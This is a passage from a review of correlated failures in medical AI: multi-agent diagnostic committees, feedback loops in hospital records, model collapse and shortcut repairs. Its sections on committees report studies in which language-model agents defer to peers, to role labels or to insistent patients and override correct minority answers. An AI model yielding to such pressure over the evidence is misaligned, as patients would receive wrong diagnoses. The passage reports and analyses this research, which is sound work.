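which gives a q of about 63%. Two competent models that agree on an exam question are probably right more often than that. The same tendency that looks alarming in the experiment, where the peers were always wrong, could therefore raise a committee's average accuracy. The counts are small, though, and real peers are most likely to agree on a wrong answer when the case is hard, which the scripted peers did not imitate.

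But deference makes an agent less useful for catching the others' mistakes, even if it improves average performance. It seems fair to call deference a shortcut when the agent could read the film but its answer stopped depending on it, as with the CheXpert devices. The label fits the NIH films less well, because the agent could read little from those films on its own.

### Committees with real discussions

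In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025) examined unscripted discussions with a method they call MedAgentAudit. Unlike tests with scripted peers, these discussions can show how often agents mislead one another when nobody plants an error. The researchers ran six published committee designs on six sets of medical questions, three with images and three without. They repeated this with four underlying models, using the same model for every agent in a committee. This produced 14,400 cases, about 100 for each combination of design, question set and model.

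The table gives the average accuracy over the 24 pairings of a model with a question set, calculated from the published results. The last column counts the pairings in which the committee did better than, the same as, or worse than the model alone.

| System | How it reaches an answer | Average accuracy | Better / same / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | One direct answer | 73.7% | |
| ColaCare | Specialists review a coordinator's summary | 74.3% | 12 / 3 / 9 |
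| MAC | General experts debate under a supervisor | 74.3% | 10 / 3 / 11 |
| MDAgents | Harder cases go to larger teams | 74.0% | 9 / 6 / 9 |
| ReConcile | Agents read one another's answers, then vote | 73.6% | 10 / 2 / 12 |
| MedAgents | Recruited specialists revise a joint report | 73.3% | 11 / 2 / 11 |
| HealthcareAgent | Safety reviewers check a first analysis | 70.2% | 5 / 1 / 18 |

The committees did better than the single model in 57 of 144 comparisons, the same in 17 and worse in 70. On average, five of the six committee designs scored within a percentage point of the single model, but the differences were larger in some comparisons. With Gemini 3 Flash, all six designs scored higher than the single model on a set of radiology questions (72% to 79%, against 69%). With GPT-5.2, all six scored lower on questions about research abstracts (67% to 72%, against 77%).

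Those runs of six are less conclusive than they look, because all six committees share one baseline of 100 questions, and a baseline score that was high or low by chance would shift every comparison. The single model also gave only one short answer per question, so where a committee did better, the cause could be the discussion or just the extra attempts.

Zhu and colleagues had a separate model, also Gemini 3 Flash, check the discussion transcripts for ten kinds of failure. It flagged authority bias in 28.76% of cases, meaning that the final answer followed an agent because of its role or the style of its answer, without a check against the case. In one discussion of a pelvic CT scan, two specialists held to one answer, but the agent that wrote the conclusion chose the other because it came from the agent labelled "Radiology".

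According to the auditor, the committee overrode a correct minority in 5.11% of cases. In one case, a radiology agent correctly reported enlarged ventricles in a brain scan, but the committee kept the majority's verdict that they were normal. The denominator includes cases in which all the agents agreed from the start, so the rate must be higher among cases that had a correct minority.

The auditor also made mistakes. Medical experts reviewed 20 flagged and 20 unflagged steps for each kind of failure. They upheld 13 of the 20 flags for authority bias and 14 of the 20 for overridden minorities, and found no missed failures of either kind among the unflagged steps. If the same proportions held for whole cases, the true rates would be about 19% for authority bias and 3.6% for overridden minorities. These corrections are approximate because the experts judged single steps and agreed only moderately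 on these two failures.

The auditor found authority bias in 35% of first-round summaries, 63% of second-round summaries and 69% of third-round summaries. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a bias that strengthens with discussion. But several of the designs stop as soon as the agents agree, so only disputed cases reach the later rounds, and this selection alone could produce a rise.

Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues know what the agent would have answered alone, but its peers followed a script. Zhu and colleagues recorded real exchanges but did not ask each agent the same question without the transcript, so they can't say how many answers the discussion changed. They could have found out by privately re-querying the agents in all 14,400 cases.

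### A bias that appears only in the group

A group of agents can also develop a shared preference that nobody gave them. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) demonstrated this with a non-medical game. In each turn, the program pairs two of 24 agents at random, and each picks a letter from a list. If the letters match, both agents gain 100 points, and otherwise both lose 50. Each agent receives a record of its own last five turns but no information about the rest of the group. With all four models tested, the whole group ended up using the same letter.

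Some letters became the group's choice much more often than others, although any letter would have worked equally well. The researchers traced this in a version with only the letters Q and M. Llama 3.1 agents with no record of earlier turns chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is not a significant preference. By the third turn, they chose M 56.3% of the time. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next in 84.8% of cases. When the letters were swapped, it chose Q in only 45.1%. Each success with M made both agents more likely to play it again, so the small imbalance grew until it determined which letter the group chose.

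This bias was absent only from agents with an empty record, although the researchers describe it as a collective bias that is absent from individual agents. They found it by giving a single agent a history that triggered it. For clinical committees, this suggests testing one agent with the kinds of transcript it will receive in use, as well as with the case alone.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that the agents developed anything. Language models were probably trained on descriptions of such games and may just be reproducing the known result. When Barrie and Törnberg described the game to 14 models, most recognised it as a coordination game and gave the best move, which is to repeat a successful choice. They also object that the program narrows an agent's options after a match, which makes further matches more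 likely.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) argue that knowing the game does not tell an agent which letter to prefer. They add that some Llama 3.1 groups switched from a letter everyone had agreed on to the other one, although a player who knew the game would have kept the agreed letter. The reply is convincing about the bias towards particular letters, but less convincing about the agreement itself, because knowledge of the game could well have contributed to it.

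### Do newer models still follow the group?

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may be harder to sway. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, tested 13 models of varying ability, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each agent chose four of 48 unfamiliar songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Some groups of 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far, and others also saw the songs sorted by popularity. A further 1,440 agents per model saw no counts. The counts came from earlier agents' choices and were not scripted, so a lead that arose by chance could grow.

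In all 13 models, agents that saw the counts made different recommendations from agents that chose independently. When songs were listed in order of popularity, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to independent agents did, again in every model. More capable models followed the counts less. GPT-5 was about as susceptible to a sorted list as the people in an earlier experiment with a similar design, and most of the other models were more susceptible. This is evidence that better models reduce the problem without removing it. However, there is no correct answer about a song, so following popular taste is not an error in the way that missing a tumour is.

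*The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) is closer to medicine, although the pressure comes from a patient, who insists on a wrong diagnosis over three turns of conversation, and not from other agents. On average, the models switched to the patient's belief in 23.2% of cases, and in 32.1% when that belief closely resembled the correct diagnosis. The two best performers were recent models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. In the conversations where the wrong diagnosis was closest to the correct one, Luna adopted the patient's belief in 15.7% but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%, so in about a quarter it moved to a diagnosis the patient had not suggested. An adoption rate like the one Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues used would miss those changes, because it counts only switches to an asserted answer.

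## Can one model's errors reach another through records and training data?

AI agents can copy a peer's wrong answer within one discussion, but an error can also spread from one model to another over years, through the hospital records that developers use to train the later model. The two models may come from different companies and never exchange a message. Most of the evidence comes from simulations in which researchers alter old hospital records to show what they might contain if a model had been in use.

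### When a warning changes the outcome

Suppose a model correctly warns that a patient is likely to die, her doctors treat her more intensively, and she survives. Her record now shows signs of high risk followed by a good outcome. A new model trained on many such records will underestimate the risk that those signs indicate.

Ordinary treatment can have the same effect without any model. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) mentions a model that learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The usual explanation is that hospitals treated the asthma patients more intensively.

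Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the effect of a model's warnings using about 130,000 intensive-care admissions from Boston and New York (*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, 2022; published in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023). They set each model to catch 90% of cases and varied the share of correct warnings that led doctors to prevent the predicted outcome.

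In the first simulation, the researchers divided the Boston records into ten periods and trained a model on one period to predict death. They then changed some recorded deaths in the next period to survivals, as if doctors had acted on the model's warnings, and retrained the model on the altered records. In the second simulation, a model predicted acute kidney injury, which can lead to death, so preventing the injury also prevented some deaths. The researchers then trained a new model on the altered records to predict death. In the third simulation, both models ran at once, and a prediction became invalid if doctors had already changed the patient's care because of another prediction.

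| Simulation | Assumed influence on care | Measure | Without influence | With influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, first round | 5% of correct warnings prevent a death | Specificity | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Retraining, average of all rounds | 5% | Specificity | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| | 50% | Specificity | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| New model after the kidney model | 5% of correct warnings prevent the injury | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 |
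| | 50% | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Two models at once | Doctors act on 75% of correct warnings | Accuracy, kidney injury | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| | | Accuracy, death | 0.49 | 0.35 |

Specificity is the share of survivors the model correctly does not flag. For the published version, ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives specificity losses of 9% to 39% after one retraining and 8% to 15% for the new model. These losses are relative to the starting value, so the fall from 0.44 to 0.27 is a loss of 39%, or 17 percentage points.

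The second simulation shows most directly how one model can affect another. The new model's training data contained 1,074 deaths, of which 404 followed a kidney injury. At the 5% rate, the kidney model prevented only 18 deaths, but the new model's specificity still dropped by five points. Its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.83 at worst, so a developer who looked only at the AUC would see little change.

The retraining losses are harder to interpret because Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model correctly judged safe would die because staff paid them less attention. If a tenth of all patients would otherwise die, this assumption adds about four deaths per 1,000 patients, nearly as many as the warnings prevent at the 5% rate. These deaths occur among patients who looked healthy, so a model that must still catch 90% of deaths has to flag many more survivors. Part of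 the loss may therefore come from the assumed neglect rather than from successful treatment.

The third simulation assumes that a change in care makes every earlier prediction wrong, which isn't true, and the loss of accuracy follows almost directly from that assumption. At the 75% rate, 30% of the predictions of death became invalid, and accuracy fell by 28%.

Vaid and colleagues point out that treatment can't change a diagnosis that was already true at the time of the scan. A model that reads X-rays is therefore less exposed to this problem than one that predicts death, though errors can still reach it through the labels.

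### When the same software writes the labels

The program that extracted CheXpert's labels from radiologists' reports also labeled the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR. Separate models trained on these collections therefore learn from many of the same wrong labels, such as the false pneumonia label that Rafferty and Rajan found.

Random labelling errors do limited harm because they give a network no consistent pattern to learn, but errors that accompany a cue are worse. Suppose the program always misreads one phrase as a sign of pneumonia, and radiologists use that phrase mostly for bedside X-rays. Every network trained on the program's labels could then learn to associate the word "PORTABLE" with pneumonia, even if the disease were no more common on those films.

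The mistake would count as correct on an internal test, because the same program labelled the test films. It could also count as correct on an external test if the second hospital's labels came from that program. Researchers have documented individual labelling errors, but nobody seems to have measured how many joint failures of medical models such errors cause.

### When a doctor accepts a false alarm

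Clinicians can also put a model's errors into the record by acting on them. Adam and colleagues simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care patients, about 10% of whom died. In their scenario, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctor trusts it and gives only palliative care, and the patient dies. The record then makes the wrong prediction look correct, and the next version of the model learns from it.

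When the simulated doctors followed every prediction, the false alarm rate rose with each update, while the AUC of a simple model stayed about the same. A small calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients would survive with normal care, and developers set the alarm threshold so that the model wrongly flags 20% of them, or 180. If all 180 die, the record contains only 720 survivors, none of whom the model flagged. The developers then lower the threshold until the model again flags 20% of recorded survivors, or 144 of the 720. Among 900 similar new patients, the model would now wrongly flag 180 + 144 = 324, or 36%. After another update, it would wrongly flag 49%.

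The model still ranks the patients in the same order, so its AUC doesn't change. The rise was slower in the simulation than in this example because the researchers also used the original, unaltered records to set the threshold.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, examined which models deteriorate fastest. When the initial rate of false alarms was 20%, large networks got worse much faster than simple models, because they can fit the wrong labels more closely. At 10%, network size made no clear difference. The AUC of the large networks also fell, but the researchers could see this only because they had the original outcomes. A hospital has only the altered record, and the model may even appear to improve when measured against it.

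Hospitals often test a new model in a silent trial, where it makes predictions about current patients but doctors don't see the predictions. Such a trial can't reveal this problem, because hidden predictions can't change anyone's care.

Both studies describe a worst case, because few wrong predictions of death would cause a death, and doctors don't follow every prediction. In the 2020 simulations, the false-alarm rate rose more slowly when doctors sometimes relied on their own judgement. A wrong diagnosis can enter the record more easily, though, since a doctor only has to sign a report that contains the model's wrong reading.

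### How a marker can become a stronger cue

The same process can strengthen a shortcut. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays with a metal marker and 1,000 without, and 100 patients in each group have pneumonia, so the marker is unrelated to pneumonia there. The hospital uses a model from elsewhere that has learned to associate the marker with pneumonia. The model finds every case and makes no mistakes on X-rays without a marker, but it wrongly flags 20% of the healthy patients whose X-rays have one.

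If clinicians accept half of the 180 false alarms, the records will contain 190 pneumonia cases among the films with a marker (19%) and 100 among the others (10%). A rule that used only the marker would have an AUC of 0.50 against the true diagnoses but 0.59 against the recorded ones.

The record also makes the model look better than it is. The model flagged 280 films that had a marker, and 100 of them showed pneumonia, so it was right 36% of the time. Scored against the record, it appears to be right about 190 of them, or 68%.

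Now suppose a developer trains a second model on this record. It flags the kinds of healthy patient that the record wrongly calls sick, who make up 10% of the healthy patients with a marker, and 20% of the rest. Its false-alarm rate on films with a marker is therefore 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 28%. If clinicians accept a share a of the false alarms, and qₙ is the false-alarm rate of the nth model, then:

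qₙ₊₁ = aqₙ + 0.2(1 − aqₙ)

The table shows the recorded prevalence among films with a marker. The true prevalence is always 10%, and so is the recorded prevalence among films without a marker.

| False alarms that clinicians accept | After the first model | After the second | After the third | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 14.5% | 15.4% | 15.6% | 15.6% |
| Half | 19.0% | 22.6% | 24.0% | 25.0% |
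| All | 28.0% | 42.4% | 53.9% | 100% |

The link between marker and disease grows but then levels off if clinicians reject some of the false alarms. If they accept all of them, it keeps growing until every patient with a marker is recorded as having pneumonia.

The example may overstate the growth after the first round because it assumes that the new model learns every recorded error. When clinicians reject half of the false alarms at random, similar patients appear in the record under both labels, which makes the error harder to learn. Consistent with this, Adam and colleagues found that a model deteriorated less when doctors corrected a random half of its errors than when it made half as many errors and doctors accepted them all.

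The second model could be a separate product rather than an update of the first. Any company's model trained on this hospital's films would learn the same false link, even if the company's own earlier data contained no marker.

### Reports and images written by a model

Models now also write some of the records. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, cite a figure of 31.5% for US hospitals with generative AI in their clinical work in 2024. They tested what could happen if later models learned from the AI's output.

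Researchers trained a language model on 216,307 real radiology reports from Boston and had it write new ones. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model on only those generated reports, and repeated this until they had four generations trained on generated text. The reports' vocabulary shrank from 12,078 words to about 200. In a sample of the last generation's reports, masses, nodules and fractures no longer appeared, while pneumonia, effusion and enlarged hearts still did.

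This experiment used GPT-2, a very small model from 2019. A larger, newer model, Qwen3-8B, failed differently on 1,000 notes about glaucoma patients. Its vocabulary more than tripled because it added irrelevant words, but terms for specific types of glaucoma became 78.5% less frequent. A developer who checked only the variety of words would have thought the notes were improving.

The decline occurred even with real images. He and colleagues trained a report writer on 9,781 chest X-rays, giving each generation the same real X-rays with the previous generation's reports. The share of unique reports fell from 96.2% to 0.9%. Detection of an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs or consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) fell from over 80% to below 10%. Among X-rays with a serious abnormality, the share of reports with no acute findings rose from 13.3% to 40.3%.

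The results for pneumothorax contradict each other. In one analysis, the share of cases detected fell from 82% to 30%. In another, the share of all films reported as showing pneumothorax rose from 34.2% to 95.2%, although the models also described 95.2% of films as normal. The counting program may have overlooked the "no" in "no pneumothorax", a phrase that normal reports often include. Until somebody resolves the conflict, these figures can't support the preprint's claim that pneumothorax vanished from the reports.

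Rare findings can disappear from reports even without repeated training. *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?* (2026) tested programs that write reports on CT scans. The existing programs detected between 0% and 8.8% of cases for the rarest quarter of findings, compared with 19% to 30% for the most common ones. If ten of every 1,000 scans showed a rare finding, even the best of these programs would report fewer than one of the ten on average. A model trained on those reports would have almost no examples of the finding to learn from. But a new program in the same study detected about 62% of both rare and common findings, so the loss isn't inevitable.

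The experiments by He and colleagues are also more extreme than current practice, because each generation trained only on the previous one's reports. *Position* (2025), a critique of research on such "model collapse", argues that discarding all earlier data after every round is unrealistic. The experiments partly support this objection. He and colleagues measured how poorly a model predicted the words of real reports, using a score called perplexity (lower is better). After four generations without real data, perplexity rose from about 5 to 212, but it reached only 8 when a quarter of the training reports were real. However, that model's own reports used just 43 different words, so the real data had not restored their variety.

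Doctors who correct reports before saving them would also weaken the effect. He and colleagues asked two physicians to edit 100 generated discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable. The physicians rewrote 57% of the text from a model trained on real summaries and 88% of the text from the last two generations. He and colleagues argue that doctors in a hurry would miss errors in fluent text. That is plausible, but these physicians were not in a hurry and evidently noticed the errors.

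Generated images showed a similar pattern. Over four generations, pneumonia and consolidation became rarer in the generated X-rays, enlarged hearts remained common, and the share of male patients rose from 53% to 70%. He and colleagues also trained classifiers on either 5,000 real or 5,000 generated X-rays and tested them on real ones. The classifiers trained on generated X-rays had an AUC 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for fractures than those trained on real ones.

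Other researchers have had better results with a single generation of synthetic images. In *Synthetic bone marrow images augment real samples*, classifiers for acute leukaemia did about as well on real patients when synthetic images replaced a growing share of the real training images. *Generative artificial intelligence enables the generation of bone scintigraphy images* reports that synthetic bone scans helped networks generalise when real ones were scarce. A network trained on only 181 real scans had an internal AUC of 0.44, no better than chance.

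These successes don't contradict the failures, because a generator trained directly on real images has not gone through several rounds of losing rare features. *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis*, a review, places the risk mainly after more than three rounds. But even one round could copy a hospital's markers or scanner style into the synthetic images. If several companies trained on those images, their models could learn the same shortcut, a possibility none of these experiments tested.

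### What hospitals have observed, and when updating helps

In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* described feedback loops of this kind as "not yet observed in healthcare", although researchers had noted them in predictive policing. The 2022 paper by Adam and colleagues cites an analysis suggesting that price estimates from the property website Zillow pushed up the prices of homes they had overvalued.

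The closest evidence from a hospital concerns CHARTwatch, a model that has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, surveyed clinicians about 100 consecutive alerts. The clinicians had expected 36 of them, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act on alerts they agreed with, so the first step of the process, from prediction to care, occurs in practice.

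The later steps have so far only been simulated. From what they saw in the hospital, the researchers estimated that each retraining of CHARTwatch on records it had influenced would lower its AUC by less than 2%, and that these losses would add up. In the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, the AUC fell by 9.5% after one retraining, even though they assumed that fewer of the warnings prevented harm. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend heavily on the model, the patients and the assumptions.

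Never updating a model is also risky, because patients and treatments change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, Guan and Bates's 2025 review of how medical models deteriorate, describes research in which models based on older data did worse than those trained on recent data. In Adam and colleagues' 2020 simulations, when predictions had no influence on the records, a model updated every year until 2019 did much better than one trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated. But when the simulated doctors followed every prediction, the old model did better.

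A hospital that has to choose between the two needs to know how much its records reflect earlier predictions, and most records don't contain that information. *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes tagging records that a model has influenced and pausing retraining when too many are tagged, but reports that no hospital system is known to do this.

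## What reduces the risk, in one model and in a group?

Pausing retraining keeps a model's errors out of later models, but it does not fix a shortcut the model has already learned. Developers can weaken a shortcut by changing the training data, the images or the training procedure. Most experiments on these repairs gave the model one known cue, so they show how well a repair works once somebody has found the shortcut.

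### Balancing the cue across diagnoses

A cue does not help a model predict disease if it is equally common among sick and healthy patients in the training data, as Zech's experiment with balanced hospitals showed. Developers can create this balance by leaving out some X-rays or by showing the model rare combinations of cue and diagnosis more often.

Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024) tried the second method in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*. They used CheXpert films and deliberately linked pleural effusion to the patient's sex. The training data contained 10,400 films of women without an effusion and 10,400 of men with one, but only 546 of women with an effusion and 546 of men without. To balance the four groups, they had to use each rare film about 19 times as often as each common one. On test films with the link reversed, a network trained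 normally had an AUC of 0.46, while one trained with balanced groups had an AUC of 0.80.

Balancing takes little computing time, but it requires a label for the cue on every film and enough films of the rare combinations. If every collapsed lung in a collection has a drain, there are no films of a collapsed lung without a drain to repeat. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, add that balancing becomes harder with many hospitals, and that someone who has only the finished model can't do it.

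### Removing the cue from the image

Developers can crop or cover a cue that always appears in the same place, such as a marker in the corner. This often leaves other signals that go with the marker. Dack and Dai's networks could still recognise a film's source after such cropping. Cropping also doesn't help with a chest drain, because the drain lies across the area the model needs. A tight mask can hide the disease, as one did with the fluid around the lungs in Sourget's experiment.

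Developers can also swap the cue between training examples so that it no longer accompanies the diagnosis, a method Müller and Berens list in their review of earlier work. Like cropping, this works only on a cue that the developer can isolate.

### Learning the features from another task

Transfer learning reuses what a network has learned for one diagnosis to make another diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues tested whether this could prevent a shortcut, using X-rays from 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. They trained a model to detect heart failure on data in which the patients with heart failure were exactly those aged 63 or older.

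In one study, researchers first trained a whole network to detect pneumonia, using data in which pneumonia was unrelated to age. They then froze everything except the final layer, which combines 1,024 features into one score, and trained only that layer on heart failure. The layer could reweight the existing features but could not create a new one for age. On 111 test patients whose age was unrelated to heart failure, this network's AUC was 0.84 (95% interval 0.73 to 0.92), compared with 0.66 (0.54 to 0.77) for a network trained in the usual way.

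The method needs a first task that is mostly free of the same cue. To test how much of the cue it could tolerate, the researchers blurred some images slightly more than others and varied how strongly the blur was linked to pneumonia. A weak link did little harm, but when the link was strong and the blur was easy to detect, the result was almost as bad as with ordinary training. The two diagnoses must also share visible signs, as pneumonia and heart failure do when both leave fluid in the lungs. Freezing an encoder also preserves any bias it already has, a problem Glocker and colleagues found in a commercial encoder.

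A network can also learn features from radiologists' reports by training to match each X-ray to its report, as CLIP does with pictures and captions. Reports rarely mention a hospital's marker, so the marker should help little with the matching.

Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, tested this idea by stamping symbols on training films. Each symbol indicated one of five diagnoses and was usually correct. They then briefly retrained the networks on films without symbols, and tested them on films where each symbol was put on patients who did not have the diagnosis it indicated. An ordinary network's AUC fell to 0.012. The network trained with reports scored 0.648, so it still used the symbols, but much less.

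Training with reports lowered performance when there was no shortcut to avoid. Among networks trained on films without the symbols, the one trained with reports had an average AUC of 0.812 on clean films, compared with 0.867 for the ordinary network. Most of that loss came from one finding, atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. Reports are also unlikely to keep a model from relying on cues that radiologists write about, such as chest drains.

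### Separating the disease from the cue

Instead of hoping that a network will ignore a cue, developers can give the cue its own place in the network. Müller and Berens compared several ways of doing this, again with effusion and sex on CheXpert films. Their encoder reduces each film to four numbers. Two of them must predict the effusion and the other two the patient's sex. Training minimises

classification error + λ × dependence between the two pairs

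where λ sets how heavily the dependence counts. The methods differ mainly in how they measure it. Distance correlation compares how far apart films are in each pair of numbers. The mutual-information method trains an additional network to estimate how much one pair reveals about the other. An adversarial method uses a single set of features and adjusts the encoder so that a second classifier can no longer read the patient's sex from them.

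In the training data, 95% of films followed the link between sex and effusion. The table shows the AUC on the ordinary test set and on one where the link was reversed. It also shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the disease features (chance is 50%).

| Method | AUC, ordinary test | AUC, link reversed | Sex read from disease features | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
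| No correction | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 min |
| Balancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 min |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 19 min |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 min |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 min |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 min |

Balancing alone did almost as well as the best methods, although the model's disease features still encoded sex to some extent. Müller and Berens recommend combining balancing with distance correlation. On chest X-rays, the combination's advantage of 0.01 over balancing alone is much smaller than the variation between training runs. The evidence for combining them is stronger on their eye scans, where an artificial filter served as the cue. When the link between the filter and the disease was reversed, the AUC was 0.74 without correction, 0.90 with balancing and 0.98 with both methods.

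These methods need the cue's label too, and they helped less when the link in the training data was weaker. They also deal with one cue at a time. Müller and Berens warn that a model may shift to another spurious cue once training suppresses the first.

### Searching for the cue automatically

A method that finds cues by itself would remove much of the labelling work. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested one on pneumothorax and chest drains. Their training set contained 576 films showing both a collapsed lung and a drain, and 576 showing neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly and there were no exceptions to repeat during training.

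The researchers used an existing encoder and broke its representations into 12,288 simpler features. They kept the 120 that best separated the two kinds of film and had a language model describe each one and score how likely it was to be a cue rather than a sign of a collapsed lung. The high-scoring features represented things such as drains, heart-monitor leads, image borders and the printed text on portable films. They then trained the classifier with a penalty for relying on the part of the representation that corresponded to these features.

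The measure of success was accuracy in the worst-performing of four groups: patients with and without a collapsed lung, each with and without a chest drain. That accuracy was 33.3% without correction. Training on balanced data raised it to 56.0%, and some versions of the automatic method matched or exceeded that.

The classifier remained poor, since even 56% is close to guessing on a yes-or-no question. Each test group had only 25 patients, so the 95% interval for that figure is about 37% to 73%. The method also depended on drain labels more than the word "automatic" suggests. The researchers used these labels to choose the settings and to balance the set of 600 films by drain before sorting it with the language model's features. However, the search suggested cues that nobody had listed, which the auditing methods described earlier can't do.

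### When a correction does not carry over

A correction that works on one hospital's patients can fail on another's. *On Mitigating Shortcut Learning for Fair Chest X-Ray Classification Under Distribution Shift* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested five existing correction methods on models for four diseases. They could reduce performance differences between demographic groups on the original data, but the improvement often disappeared at five outside hospitals.

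*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) extended the work to six collections of chest X-rays and to images of skin and eyes. The preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), reports that models with the best trade-offs on the original data often lost that position on outside data. A model had one of the best trade-offs if no other model could beat it on fairness without doing worse on overall AUC. One plausible reason for the change is that a correction evens out the errors for one hospital's mixture of patients and scanners, and the errors become uneven again at a hospital with a different mixture.

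Some researchers doubt that models should ignore demographic information. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that forcing them to do so is likely to harm performance in all groups without guaranteeing equal treatment. It recommends measuring performance in each group, and argues that encoding a patient's group does not by itself prove that a model is unfair.

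### Does repairing each model protect the group?

None of these repair studies counted joint failures, so we have to work out the effect on a group of models from examples. In the earlier example of three models with a shared shortcut, all three were wrong about the 8% of patients who had a drain but no collapsed lung, and each was wrong about 2.2% of the others. If one company repairs its model so that it is wrong about only 2.2% of each group of patients, the share of patients all three models get wrong falls from 8.0% to about 0.2%.

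A majority vote, however, is still wrong for about 8.1% of patients, because the two unrepaired models outvote the repaired one. If a second company repairs its model, the vote's error rate falls to about 0.5%. A hospital that uses a vote therefore gains little until most of the models are repaired, while one that investigates every disagreement gains from the first repair.

Repairs can also make joint failure more common. Suppose two models each get 10% of patients wrong because of different shortcuts. If their errors are independent, both models are wrong on about 1% of patients. Both companies then remove their shortcuts, and each model gets only 5% of patients wrong, but these are the same patients because both models now miss the same faint signs. Each model's error rate has halved, but joint failure has risen from 1% to 5%. Something similar could happen if both companies suppressed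 the chest drain shortcut and both models then relied on the word "PORTABLE" instead.

### A test for a group of models

A hospital can test a group of models by running each one separately on the same patients and checking the answers against diagnoses that don't depend on any of the models, such as those from a later CT scan. The testers then count the patients whom several models misdiagnose, and break that count down by any cue they suspect the models are relying on.

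The table shows invented results for two pneumothorax models, A and B, on 1,000 patients. The last column gives the number of joint failures expected if the models' errors were independent, which is A's errors times B's errors divided by the number of patients in the row.

| Patients | Number | A wrong | B wrong | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, drain | 150 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 0.4 |
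| Collapsed lung, no drain | 50 | 20 | 18 | 15 | 7.2 |
| No collapse, drain | 50 | 25 | 22 | 19 | 11.0 |
| No collapse, no drain | 750 | 30 | 30 | 2 | 1.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 81 | 79 | 37 | 6.4 |

Each model is correct for 92% of patients, which might satisfy a buyer. But both models are wrong about the same 37 patients, which gives a homogenization ratio of 5.8. Of these patients, 34 are among the 100 for whom relying on the drain gives the wrong answer.

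Adding up the joint failures expected in each of the four groups gives about 20 instead of 6.4, because both models do badly in the same groups. The other 17 or so joint failures are still unexplained, and could be due to hard films or another cue. A small collapse that is hard to see could explain failures on films without drains, but not on the films of the 19 patients with a drain and no collapse, so those are the best films to edit when checking for the shortcut.

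If one model will receive another's answers in use, the models need to be tested again under that condition. Suppose model B now receives A's answer along with each film. Of the 44 patients about whom only A was wrong, B adopts the wrong answer for 22. Of the 42 about whom only B was wrong, B corrects its answer for 25. If B never changes an answer that A shares, its errors fall from 79 to 76, but joint failures rise from 37 to 59. Measuring only B's accuracy would show a small improvement and miss the rise in joint failures.

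If B is a language model, the test should repeat the questions without showing B A's answers, to measure how often B's answers change without A's influence. The test should include any instructions that B will receive in use, since an instruction to review A's answer critically might reduce B's 25 corrections as well as its 22 adoptions. Once the system is running, operators can use private re-queries to track how often B changes its answer.

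### How many patients the test needs

Finding no joint failures in a test does not mean that none will occur. If the true rate is r, the probability of seeing none in n patients is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 / n

If a test on 300 patients finds no joint failures, the true rate could still be about 1%, by what statisticians call the rule of three. In a hospital that takes 50,000 films a year, that would be 500 patients. Two models whose errors are independent, each wrong on about 10% of patients, would also fail together on about 1%, so this result is barely enough to suggest that the hospital's models do better than that.

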